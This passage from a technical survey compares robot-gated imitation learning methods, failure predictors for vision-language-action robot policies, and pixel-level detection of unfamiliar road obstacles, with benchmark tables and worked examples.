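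SafeDAgger tends to produce short interventions because its classifier also decides when they end and may wrongly predict that the learner is ready. LazyDAgger uses the classifier only to start an intervention. While the human is in control, the learner continues to propose actions, so the gate can directly measure how much they differ from the human's. The gate returns control to the learner when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold, a form of the hysteresis used in Simplex gates. LazyDAgger also adds small random errors to the human's actions during training, so that the training data include recoveries from a wider range of states.

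On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Its interventions were longer, so the total workload was not always lower. For the third robot, LazyDAgger saved work only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

The researchers then tested the gates on a physical robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. Each method had ten trials, and the policy did not learn during them.

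| | No gate | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Switches | – | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | – | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |
| Failures with no request despite a large action difference | – | 3 | 2 |

LazyDAgger's workload was lower whenever a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action, which would be true of almost any human handover. But the two LazyDAgger thresholds were equal in this experiment, so it did not test the stricter threshold, and the improvement came from measuring the difference directly at the end of an intervention. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened when the classifier should have called the human and did not, which better rules for ending an intervention cannot fix.

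### ThriftyDAgger adds an estimate of success

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) have the robot call the human if the state is novel or if the policy is unlikely to complete the task from that state. These two tests replaced predicted action difference as the way to start an intervention.

The novelty test uses an ensemble. Five policy networks learn from different random samples of the demonstrations, and the score is the variance of their actions. It is therefore not a single-model score. The risk estimate does come from one additional network, which learns a function Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action a in state s. The risk is

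risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s))

where π(s) is the action the policy proposes. To train the network, the algorithm gives each recorded step a target value:

- 1, if the step was taken in a goal state
- γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) otherwise, where s′ is the next state and γ = 0.9999

Repeated training spreads the value of success from the goal back to earlier steps. If a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over, and the policy rarely frees it, the recorded steps seldom lead to a goal, so Q stays low even if the scene is familiar.

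The gate returns control to the policy when the policy's action is close to the human's and the risk is below its median. An engineer who can run only one policy network could keep the risk estimate and replace the ensemble with another novelty score, such as random network distillation, but the ThriftyDAgger experiments do not include this version.

### Setting thresholds from a budget of interventions

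SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger both require engineers to choose a tolerance for action difference. Tuning it for LazyDAgger means rerunning the experiment for each value, which takes up the human's time. ThriftyDAgger instead starts with a budget α, the share of time steps at which the human is willing to receive a request. It sets the threshold for each score so that a share α of past scores exceed it.

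Suppose an engineer has recorded 200 decisions and chooses a budget of 2%, or four decisions. The five highest risk scores are 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.62, so a threshold of 0.62 flags the four decisions above it. The five highest novelty scores are 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.29, so a threshold of 0.29 also flags four. If exactly one decision exceeds both thresholds, the gate flags seven of the 200, or 3.5%. To keep the total within 2%, the engineer could give each test a budget of 1%.

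The same overshoot occurred in ThriftyDAgger's main experiment. With a budget of 1%, novelty caused switches at 1.15% of steps and risk caused them at 0.79%. Each rate is close to the budget, but their total is almost twice the budget.

The engineer also has to convert flagged decisions into handovers. The delivery robot makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so 360 are flagged under a 1% budget. If they come in bursts of 60 and each burst causes one handover, there are six handovers an hour. If the assistant can accept only two, the budget would have to be about 0.33%. If the bursts are shorter in another town, the same budget would produce more handovers.

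The budget does not limit how long each intervention lasts. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, set a similar threshold so that 5% of past states exceeded it, but the expert controlled 24% of all training steps. Each intervention continued until the learner's action was close enough to the expert's.

A budget also does not set an acceptable number of failures. ThriftyDAgger recalculates its thresholds after each episode, so an excellent policy will still request help in its riskiest 1% of states. Conversely, if a week of fog raises all the scores, the thresholds will rise too, and the robot may stop requesting help in conditions where it previously would have. Fixed thresholds avoid this, but the robot may then exceed the budget when the human is busiest.

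### Tests with a peg, a cable and three robots at once

In the main simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The table shows how often each trained policy succeeded alone in 100 runs, and how it performed in 20 more runs with its gate.

| Gate | Success alone | Success with gate | Interventions in 20 runs | Human actions in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 17/20 | 81 | 396 |
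| LazyDAgger | 48% | 11/20 | 30 | 290 |
| HG-DAgger (human decides) | 57% | 20/20 | 23 | 342 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49% | 12/20 | 12 | 157 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49% | 18/20 | 30 | 237 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 20/20 | 27 | 426 |

LazyDAgger called the human much less often than SafeDAgger, but its gate raised the policy's success rate only from 48% to 55%. SafeDAgger's gate raised the success rate of a much worse policy from 24% to 85%. In this task, fewer requests meant more missed failures, so judging the gates only by the number of interruptions would have favored the worse one.

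The two partial versions of ThriftyDAgger are especially useful for judging single-model scores, because their policies performed equally well on their own. The risk estimate raised success from 49% to 60%, and the ensemble's novelty score raised it to 90%. The exact difference is uncertain with only 20 runs each, but most of the rescues seem to have depended on the novelty score, which needs five networks.

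ThriftyDAgger's 73% success rate without help is less clear evidence that it requests help at the right times, because its policy had more corrections to learn from. It collected about 4,150 human actions during training, compared with about 1,700 for HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger, in which a human decides when to take over, was also safer during training, and all 83 of its episodes succeeded, compared with 76 of 86 for ThriftyDAgger. On a block-stacking task, 124 of 125 training episodes succeeded with HG-DAgger and 111 of 120 with ThriftyDAgger.

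The physical test used a surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, guided by camera images. The ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 runs and the HG-DAgger policy in 10. With human help, both succeeded in all 15. Each needed six interventions, but the human took 23 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 41 with HG-DAgger.

In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the peg task. With the robot-operated gates, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help, but with HG-DAgger they had to watch all three robots and could not play.

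| Average per participant | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Tasks completed by the robots | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | – | 33.0 |
| Time spent controlling robots | 448 s | 415 s | 533 s | 365 s |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure. Participants found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two. SafeDAgger repeatedly called them back in very similar situations. The result is encouraging for having one person supervise several robots, though a robot arm can wait safely in a queue for help, unlike a vehicle in traffic.

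### Several right actions

Two drivers can choose different actions and both be right. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that even one person may act differently when the same state recurs, because people also respond to what happened before. The expert's action is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the learner's.

Suppose a robot approaches a bollard that it can pass on either side. The expert steers left, at −0.3, and the learner steers right, at 0.3. Their squared difference is 0.36, which is 144 times SafeDAgger's tolerance. If the learner drives straight at the bollard, the squared difference is only 0.09. By this measure, steering into the bollard is closer to the expert's action than steering safely around the other side. Diff-DAgger's score, described earlier, avoids this problem.

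How much a difference matters also depends on the task. ThriftyDAgger points out that a gripper moving through empty space can take many paths, while a small error may ruin a grasp. A single tolerance will therefore cause false alarms in open space or miss failures near the object. SafeDAgger's label has a further gap because it covers only steering. A car that stays in its lane but fails to brake for a stationary car ahead still counts as agreeing with the expert.

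ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate accepts any action that leads to success, so it is a better measure when several actions are right. It still needs a clear definition of success, which is easy to give for placing a ring on a peg but harder for driving, because a car can reach its destination after a series of near misses.

### Mistakes that never receive a label

Each SafeDAgger classifier learns from states that earlier versions of the policy reached. After the policy is retrained, the algorithm can update the labels by comparing the new policy's actions with the stored expert actions, but it cannot add states that only the new policy will reach. For example, once a delivery robot learns to cross a junction that used to stop it, it enters streets the classifier has no data on.

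Zhang and Cho expect the classifier to handle unfamiliar states better than the policy, because it has its own training set and an easier task, which may only require telling a crowded road from an empty one. In their sample frames, the classifier seemed to respond to other cars and sharp bends. But they collected its extra training data with the expert driving, so the data contains few of the positions that a poor driver would reach.

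SafeDAgger has another blind spot because the expert labels only the frames where the classifier predicts disagreement. If the classifier wrongly passes a frame as safe, the expert never labels it, and the next classifier cannot learn from the error. An engineer can reduce this problem by having the expert label a small random sample of the frames that the classifier passed. This requires extra queries, but it also gives an estimate of how many disagreements the classifier misses.

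ThriftyDAgger depends less on the expert's labels because the outcome of a run shows whether the policy succeeded. In the peg task, the researchers let the policy complete ten test runs every 2,000 steps and used them to train the risk estimate. This works well for a simulated arm, but letting a car finish failed runs on a public road would be too dangerous.

### Gates that adapt to the learner or the helper

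Cai and colleagues criticise ensemble-based gates such as ThriftyDAgger's because the networks may agree in a familiar state even when their action is wrong. In one of their driving examples, the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert thought an intervention was necessary, but the ensemble's disagreement did not trigger a request.

AIM again uses the difference between the learner's and expert's actions, but its score changes as the learner does. It trains a single network to assign −1 to the expert's action in each corrected state, and +1 to the learner's current action if it differs too much from the expert's. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions receive +1. A second training rule passes high scores back to earlier steps, so that the gate can call the expert before the disagreement occurs. Without this rule, the learner's final success rate fell from 82% to 57%.

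In a driving simulator, each method could use about 2,000 steps of expert control. The AIM policy then completed 82% of test drives and the ThriftyDAgger policy 58%, while the expert completed 84%. The expert controlled a similar share of training steps under both methods, 24% for AIM and 21% for ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's advantage came mainly from when it requested help.

The policies drove the test routes without a gate, so these results concern training and do not show how many failures AIM would catch in service. The experts were neural networks that responded immediately and consistently, and Cai and colleagues did no tests with people. A correct action that differs from the expert's still counts as a reason to call for help.

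A person's intervention may also fail to help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that explores tunnels while a remote operator suggests points to drive to. The gate is a network trained on records of 134 simulated runs, including what happened after each intervention. One part of the network predicts how much progress the robot would make alone, and another predicts how much it would make with help. These predictions help train the part that decides whether to ask for help.

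The researchers compared this gate with several alternatives, including fixed rules that call the operator if the robot moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explores no new area in 10 seconds. They tested it in simulation and with people supervising a physical robot. They reported that the robot explored more efficiently and made fewer unnecessary requests. Novices received better support, and experts performed no worse.

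This gate avoids comparing the robot's action with the operator's, but its training reward measures only newly explored area. A request that leads to help and progress earns between 6 and 11 points, and a step of progress without help earns 1. The reward is the same whether the robot covers a metre of tunnel safely or while sliding towards a drop. A robot that can damage itself or injure someone would therefore need a separate trigger for danger.

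## Predicting task failure from labelled robot runs

Engineers can also train a failure predictor on a robot's own runs. They let the policy attempt its tasks many times and label each run as a success or a failure. They then train a small network to distinguish successful from failed runs using the policy's internal activations, and use the network's output at each step as a failure score. This method does not require comparing the policy with an expert, whose action may be only one of several correct ones.

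*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes an early version of this approach for cars. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool trained a camera-based driving model on recordings of human drivers and noted where its predicted manoeuvres differed from the drivers' own. They then trained a predictor of those differences so that the car could warn its driver early. Like SafeDAgger's labels, theirs count any departure from the human's choice as an error.

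Later work on robot arms mostly used the task's outcome instead. According to *SAFE* (2025), these methods typically need a separate predictor for each task, which is impractical for a VLA that accepts any written instruction.

### One predictor for many tasks

SAFE uses the activations from the VLA's final layer, just before the model converts them into an action. The researchers plotted these activations for ten simulated tasks and found that those from failing runs clustered in the same region, regardless of the task. In one run, the activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. Two-dimensional plots like these can exaggerate clustering, so tests on unseen tasks are better evidence.

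The predictor has only one or two layers, and the researchers built two versions. The feed-forward version gives each step a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the numbers:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here e is the vector of activations, g is the small network, and σ maps its output to the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the total towards t in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. The recurrent version carries a memory from step to step and outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Either version adds less than a millisecond of computing time per decision.

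The table gives the AUROC on tasks the predictor had not trained on. LIBERO and SimplerEnv are simulated benchmarks for robot arms, and OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 are VLAs.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Flow-based score | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
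| Nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, feed-forward | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

SAFE has the best average, but most of its lead comes from SimplerEnv, where only one task per robot was unseen. Across the three LIBERO columns, SAFE's feed-forward version averages 0.76 and the nearest-neighbour method 0.75. The researchers also gave the competing methods failed runs to learn from. The nearest-neighbour score, for instance, is the distance to activations from successful runs minus the distance to those from failed runs. The labelled failures may therefore matter more than the choice of network.

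### What a whole-run label teaches

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as failure, so someone only has to record each run's outcome. But this mislabels the steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a carrot correctly and fails only when placing it in a bowl.

Suppose 20 of 40 training runs fail, all at the placing stage, and the grasps look alike in every run. Each grasping step is then labelled "failure" in half the runs, so the network's best output for those steps is 0.5. That is a correct estimate of the probability that the run will eventually fail, but it does not show when the failure begins. With only 40 runs, the network may also memorise an accidental detail, such as where the carrot lay in the failed runs.

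In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) therefore label individual steps. They went through each run frame by frame and marked the step where the robot first clearly departed from its task. If the robot recovered, they also marked the step where it did so, which means a successful run can contain failing steps. This labelling takes a lot of work, and FailureSpot is designed to need it for only 15% of the runs.

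The detector is trained in two stages. In the first, a formula produces rough labels from the policy's planned actions. The formula adds up how much successive plans disagree and how large the planned movements are, and a higher total suggests failure. In the second stage, people label the runs on which the partly trained detector is least certain, and the detector is trained again on those.

At individual steps of unseen tasks, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91 for π0, while the better version of SAFE had 0.77. For π0-FAST, the figures were 0.86 and 0.82. For OpenVLA, SAFE was slightly better, at 0.68 against 0.67. The rough labels alone gave a worse-than-chance AUROC of 0.31 for π0, probably because a stuck robot plans small movements and the formula treats these as a sign of success. Human labels corrected this, so engineers should not use such a formula without them.

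Other methods avoid step-by-step annotation altogether. Park and colleagues use only the outcome of each run, but train on pairs of one failed and one successful run with the penalty

max(0, m − max s(failed) + max s(successful))

where m is a margin. The penalty requires only the highest score in the failed run to exceed the highest score in the successful one, so the early steps can keep low scores. A second penalty finds the step where the score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. They report that the resulting alarms come close to the onset that people had annotated.

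*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) derives the onset from task phases, such as "bowl grasped", which the simulator or an automatic labeller marks. The onset is whichever comes first, the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached the first phase that the failed run never reaches. For example, if that share were 90% and 90% of successful runs had grasped the bowl by step 40, the onset for a run that never grasps it would be step 40 at the latest. Training leaves out the failed run's steps before the onset, because the policy may still have been acting as it does in successful runs.

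### Training on the steps before the failure

A gate that has to prevent harm needs an alarm before the failure begins. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a predictor, called VLA-TuG, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. It averages a VLA's activations separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, and feeds the three averages into a small recurrent network. The network outputs a failure score and the likely type of failure.

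The released dataset contains 3,180 simulated runs, about half of them failures. Testing also covered 399 runs of a real robot. Google's Gemini model labelled the runs from video, at about one cent per failed run. The onset of a failure is the earliest point at which the mistake that caused it becomes apparent or, if no single mistake caused it, the point at which an operator would take over.

Podolinsky and colleagues plotted the share of failures with an alarm at or before onset against the false positive rate. Their metric is the area under this curve up to a false positive rate of 40%, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 100. Alarms raised at random in the first step would score 20. The table compares four ways of labelling failed runs on LIBERO-X, a harder version of LIBERO. Training ignores the steps in the second column and treats any remaining steps as success.

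| Steps labelled as failure | Steps left out | New tasks | New combinations of familiar elements | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to the onset | After the onset | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Last 2.4 s before the onset | After the onset | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Whole run | None | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Last 2.4 s before the onset and all after it | None | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

The best scheme still labels many normal early steps as failure, the fault that Ma and colleagues find in SAFE, but it leaves out the steps after the failure begins. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that these later steps teach a network what a failed run looks like, which does not help it recognise a run that is about to fail. However, on a smaller set of LIBERO tasks with π0.5, whole-run labels did slightly better on unseen tasks, although the difference was within the variation between repetitions.

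FailureSpot labels the steps after the onset of a failure as failure. On LIBERO-X, it scored between 20 and 26 on unseen tasks, well below SAFE. However, Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild FailureSpot from its published description, and their metric gives no credit for an alarm just after the onset. FailureSpot is better suited to a gate that responds to a failure in progress, for example by stopping the robot from repeating a useless grasp. VLA-TuG is meant for a gate that must act before an object falls.

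On new skills, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and the recurrent version of SAFE scored 30.1, a relative gain of 30% for VLA-TuG. On new tasks, SAFE scored slightly higher. On the real robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE 25.1, both not far above 20. When the researchers moved every onset one second later, SAFE scored higher on the real robot, so the result there depends on how precisely Gemini placed the onset.

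### How often the error bounds held

Podolinsky and colleagues also choose a threshold intended to keep the false positive rate below a maximum and ensure that a minimum share of failures is detected no later than their onset. If the calibration runs do not support both requirements with 90% confidence, the method returns no threshold. The researchers trained 14 versions of the predictor on different divisions of the LIBERO-X data and checked whether both requirements were met on unseen tasks.

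The paper reports that the limit on false alarms held in up to 86% of cases, against at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% figure is for a limit of 15%, at which the method returned a threshold for only seven of the 14 versions, and the limit held for six of those. One of the two baseline methods met the same limit for two of the 14 versions. The other met it for four, or 29%, which is above the reported maximum of 21%.

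Part of the certified thresholds' advantage comes from raising fewer alarms. With the limit at 15%, they were guaranteed to catch only 15% of failures by the onset. On unseen tasks they caught 27% on average, with false alarms in 10% of successful runs, while the first baseline caught 51%, with false alarms in 26%. When the method returns no threshold, an engineer still learns before deployment that the predictor isn't good enough for the limits requested. The guarantee covers only new runs of the kind used for calibration, so the results on unseen tasks are only empirical.

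### Looking ahead with a world model

A *world model* is a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out a given action, so a monitor can use it to check predicted states as well as the current one. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model with a failure classifier. The world model predicts the outcome of the policy's next actions in a compressed feature space, and the monitor checks the predicted states for novelty and a high risk of failure. If it finds either, a person can correct the robot, and the correction becomes training data for the next version.

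*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a fleet that performs many tasks. The monitor adjusts its criteria as the robots improve, so that the robots request help less often. Ma and colleagues mention a more recent system, Foresight, which detects failures in long tasks from a world model's internal features.

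Checking predicted outcomes can give the fallback more time, but the monitor can only be as accurate as the predictions. If the world model's training data has no examples of a wet cup slipping, the model may predict a secure grasp, and the classifier will then miss the failure.

### Measuring progress without failed runs

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train only on successful runs. In a run that takes T steps, they label step t with the share of the run still to come, 1 − t/T, and fit a linear formula that estimates this share from π0.5's activations. The failure score compares the estimate r with what a run of average length μ would have left:

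s(t) = r(t) − (1 − t/μ)

If successful runs average 100 steps, a robot at step 60 should have 0.4 of the task left. If the estimate from its activations is 0.7, the score is 0.3 and the robot is behind schedule.

In simulation, the probe separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for SAFE's feed-forward version, which also learned from 300 failed runs. On unseen tasks, both scored 0.90. The probe was worse at identifying which steps were failing, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.89 on familiar tasks.

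The results on a real robot are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC averaged 0.78 over six tasks, the highest of any method, but the six values they list average 0.72, below the 0.76 average of those listed for the flow-based novelty score. In the coffee-pouring task, the probe scored 0.26 after training on all the tasks but 0.84 when that task was left out of training. Each task had only 20 test runs, so a few runs could change its AUROC considerably.

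### When a clock would do as well

Failed and successful runs differ in length, which distorts Sentinel's running totals and can also make a trained predictor look accurate. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000 on one set of LIBERO tasks. Successful runs took a median of 13 steps and failed runs 28.

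SAFE's feed-forward score is especially prone to this problem because it too is a running total. A network that outputs 0.3 at every step of every run has learned nothing, but its score still reaches 3.9 on a 13-step success and 8.4 on a 28-step failure. The progress probe's score also depends on elapsed time. At step 150 in the example above, the expected remaining share is −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the activations indicate that the task is finished. SAFE's threshold rises over the run, which reduces the effect on actual alarms, but an AUROC computed from each run's highest score does not include that correction.

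The usual true positive rate, which Agia also reports, doesn't show whether alarms come too late, because an alarm just before the time limit still counts as a detection. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) describes a simple monitor that waits until a run is about 20% longer than the 75th-percentile length of successful runs, then raises an alarm if the robot's motion collapses. It detected all 208 failures and flagged 18% of successful runs. But it could not raise an alarm before step 148 on any of the four tasks, which may be too late if the robot has already dropped something.

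An engineer can check for this weakness in three ways:

- Run a plain timer on the same test data. A learned score that does not give earlier or more accurate alarms than the timer adds little.
- Compare only runs that have lasted equally long, as Li and colleagues recommend. At step 12, for instance, the engineer computes the AUROC over all runs still in progress, so elapsed time cannot separate them.
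- Count only alarms that come before the annotated onset, as Podolinsky and colleagues do.

### Failures that the training runs did not contain

A supervised predictor learns from the failures in its training data. In Podolinsky and colleagues' real-robot data, 57% of failures were failed grasps and only 1% involved the wrong object. On LIBERO-X, 37% of failures involved the wrong object and 9% were failed grasps. A predictor trained on one of these sets would have few examples of the most common failure in the other.

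Failure prediction gets much worse even when only the task changes. When Podolinsky and colleagues removed a whole skill from training, such as pushing a button or stacking objects, VLA-TuG's score fell from 67.8 on familiar skills to 39.0 on the missing one. A Mahalanobis score that compared distances to successful and failed runs was the best method on familiar skills, at 71.2, but fell to 15.9 on the missing one.

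These tests leave tasks and skills out of training, but a left-out skill may still fail in a way the predictor has seen before. A stricter test would remove one type of failure from training, such as every dropped object, and measure how often the predictor catches it. Engineers could run this test with the failure types already recorded in VLA-TuG's dataset. Some failures may also leave little trace in the activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that this is why spilled coffee beans are hard to predict, since beans can fall by chance during a normal movement and cover only a small part of the image.

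### Keeping the predictor up to date

If retraining a policy changes what its activations represent, a predictor trained on the old activations no longer applies. Policies can also fail in different ways on the same tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, π0 commonly repeated unsuccessful grasps, π0-FAST more often swung its arm too far, and OpenVLA frequently stopped moving. A policy update that fixes one kind of failure may introduce another that is missing from the predictor's training data.

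Retraining a failure predictor takes little computing. VLA-TuG trains in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card, which Podolinsky and colleagues consider fast enough to repeat after every policy change. They did not measure how badly an outdated predictor performs. Retraining also requires new runs, and failed ones become harder to collect as the policy improves. SAFE's tests left out one task because the policy succeeded in 98% of attempts. At that rate, collecting 100 failures would take about 5,000 runs.

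Before deploying an updated policy, engineers can run the old failure predictor on test runs of the new policy, without letting it trigger handovers, and compare its alarms with the outcomes. If the predictor has become unreliable, a novelty score or progress probe can replace it until there are enough failures to retrain it. Both can be fitted using only successful runs, which a good policy produces quickly, but they also have to be refitted to the new policy's activations.

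## Detecting unexpected obstacles on the road pixel by pixel

The scores described so far give one number for a whole image or a whole run. A self-driving car must also locate the unfamiliar object, because a deer in the lane requires a different response from a deer on the verge. Researchers therefore compute a novelty score for every pixel, often using the network that already labels the scene for the driving system, which makes it a single-model score.

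### Why a lost tyre becomes road

*Semantic segmentation* assigns each pixel of an image to a class from a fixed list. Most road research uses the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a set of labelled street images, which include road, car, person, vegetation and sky. For each pixel, the network outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

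The probabilities always add up to 1, and none of them stands for "something else". For each pixel of a lost tyre, the network therefore has to divide the probability among the 19 classes, and it may give road the largest share because the tyre is dark and surrounded by asphalt. A deer may be labelled as a person or as vegetation. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that networks tend to be overconfident about objects absent from their training data.

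One way to detect unknown objects is to add a twentieth class for them, which needs its own training examples. An early version used the regions that the Cityscapes labellers had left without a class. In Chan and colleagues' obstacle test, this version did worse than the simplest score computed from the ordinary 19 classes.

### Four scores from one set of logits

The basic pixel scores need no extra training. In each case, a higher value means a less familiar pixel:

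- Maximum softmax probability: 1 − max p_c
- Entropy: −Σ p_c · ln p_c
- Maximum logit: −max z_c
- Energy: −ln Σ exp(z_c)

Suppose a network has only three classes, road, car and person, and gives a pixel on a tyre the logits 4, 1 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, which add up to 60.0, so the probability of road is 54.6/60.0, or 0.91. The table compares this pixel with two ordinary ones.

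| Pixel | Logits | Maximum softmax | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 12, 9, 9 | 0.09 | 0.37 | −12 | −12.1 |
| Tyre | 4, 1, 1 | 0.09 | 0.37 | −4 | −4.1 |
| Edge of a car | 8, 8, 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −8 | −8.7 |

The first two scores cannot separate the tyre from the asphalt, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. They also rank the pixel at the edge of the car as the least familiar, although the network is only dividing its probability between two known classes there. *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* describes such edges as a common source of false alarms. Maximum logit and energy rank the tyre first, but only because its logits are all low. Ordinary training does not ensure that unfamiliar objects produce low logits.

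### What the benchmarks contain

Lost and Found (2016), *Fishyscapes* (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan are the main public tests.

| Test | Images | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test set | 1,203 video frames from 13 German scenes in clear weather | 9 types, mostly small objects on the road |
| Fishyscapes Static | Cityscapes images | Objects pasted in by computer |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Lost and Found frames with added labels | Small real objects |
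| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 web photographs, each of a different scene | 26 types, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the image |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 photographs from Germany and Switzerland, some at night or in snow | 31 types, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, always on the road |

The Lost and Found dataset labels children and bicycles as unfamiliar objects, although the Cityscapes training data includes both. Chan and colleagues removed the images containing them and some faulty labels, which left 1,043 frames with 1,709 objects. They also keep the labels of their own test images private so that developers cannot tune a method to them.

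The usual measures are average precision and the false positive rate at 95% recall, both computed over pixels instead of runs. Large objects count for more in both. If an image contains a crate of 9,900 pixels and a brick of 100, a detector that finds only the crate has a pixel recall of 99% but misses half the objects.

Object-level measures group neighbouring pixels into regions. For each real object, the evaluator takes the flagged regions that touch it and divides the area they share with the object by the total area covered by the object and those regions, excluding pixels that belong to other real objects. The object counts as found if this ratio exceeds a threshold. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if the fraction of its area that lies on real objects is at or below the same threshold.

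Suppose an object has 400 pixels and the detector flags a region of 500, of which 360 are on the object. The overlap ratio is 360/540, or 0.67, and 0.72 of the region is correct. At a threshold of 0.5 this counts as a detection, but at 0.75 the object counts as missed and the region as a false alarm. The benchmark averages the F1 score over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. This rewards accurate outlines, although for braking it matters more whether the detector detects the object at all.

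### Training with pasted-in objects

Outlier exposure, which helped the corridor robot described earlier, can also be applied to single pixels. Engineers cut out objects from a general photo collection, such as sofas or zebras, paste them into street scenes and train the network to be unsure about them. One method adds this penalty for each pasted pixel:

−(1/19) · Σ ln p_c

The penalty is lowest when all 19 classes have the same probability, which is also when entropy reaches its maximum of ln 19, or 2.94.

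Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, tested the effect on networks with the same design. The table gives average precision and object F1 as percentages.

| Score | Obstacle track, precision | Obstacle track, F1 | Lost and Found, precision | Lost and Found, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 42.7 | 21.9 | 60.2 | 41.3 |
| Entropy | 42.7 | 15.0 | 36.9 | 30.4 |
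| Entropy after training with outlier objects | 81.5 | 38.9 | 85.4 | 58.8 |

The extra training roughly doubled average precision on both tests. Maximum logit clearly beat entropy on Lost and Found but not in average precision on the obstacle track, so the lower-logits argument does not always hold.

Shoeb and colleagues warn that a network may learn to recognise the kinds of object it trained on and still miss others. Researchers also use different outlier collections, which makes their methods hard to compare. Outlier exposure does not guarantee success either. PEBAL, a method trained this way, reached an average precision of only 5.0% on the obstacle track.

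Pasted objects also differ from the street in lighting and texture, so a network can learn to look for odd textures. It may then overlook a rubbish bin in the lane, because bins are common on the pavement. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) address this by cutting objects out of Cityscapes scenes and moving them onto the road. Adding more than 6,000 such images to two other sources of artificial obstacles raised average precision from 92.1% to 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, an older test. RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, so this is weak evidence for a two-point gain.

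### Redrawing the scene from its labels

In resynthesis, the segmentation network labels the image, a second network generates a new street scene from the labels alone, and a third compares the generated image with the original. If the first network has labelled a tyre as road, the second generates asphalt there, and the comparison reveals the difference. The second network can't copy the tyre from the original image, as an autoencoder with a long code might, because it receives only the labels.

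The drawing also differs from the original in harmless ways, such as the colour of a car. The third network has to ignore these differences, and Chan and colleagues identify it as the limiting part. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, add that complex or repetitive textures cause false alarms. In the 2021 tests, resynthesis reached an average precision of 37.2% on the obstacle track, compared with 15.7% for maximum softmax. A related method, which erases patches of road and fills them in from their surroundings, reached 52.6%. Running additional image-generating networks on every frame takes a lot of computation, and later research has mostly moved to other approaches.

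### Scoring whole regions

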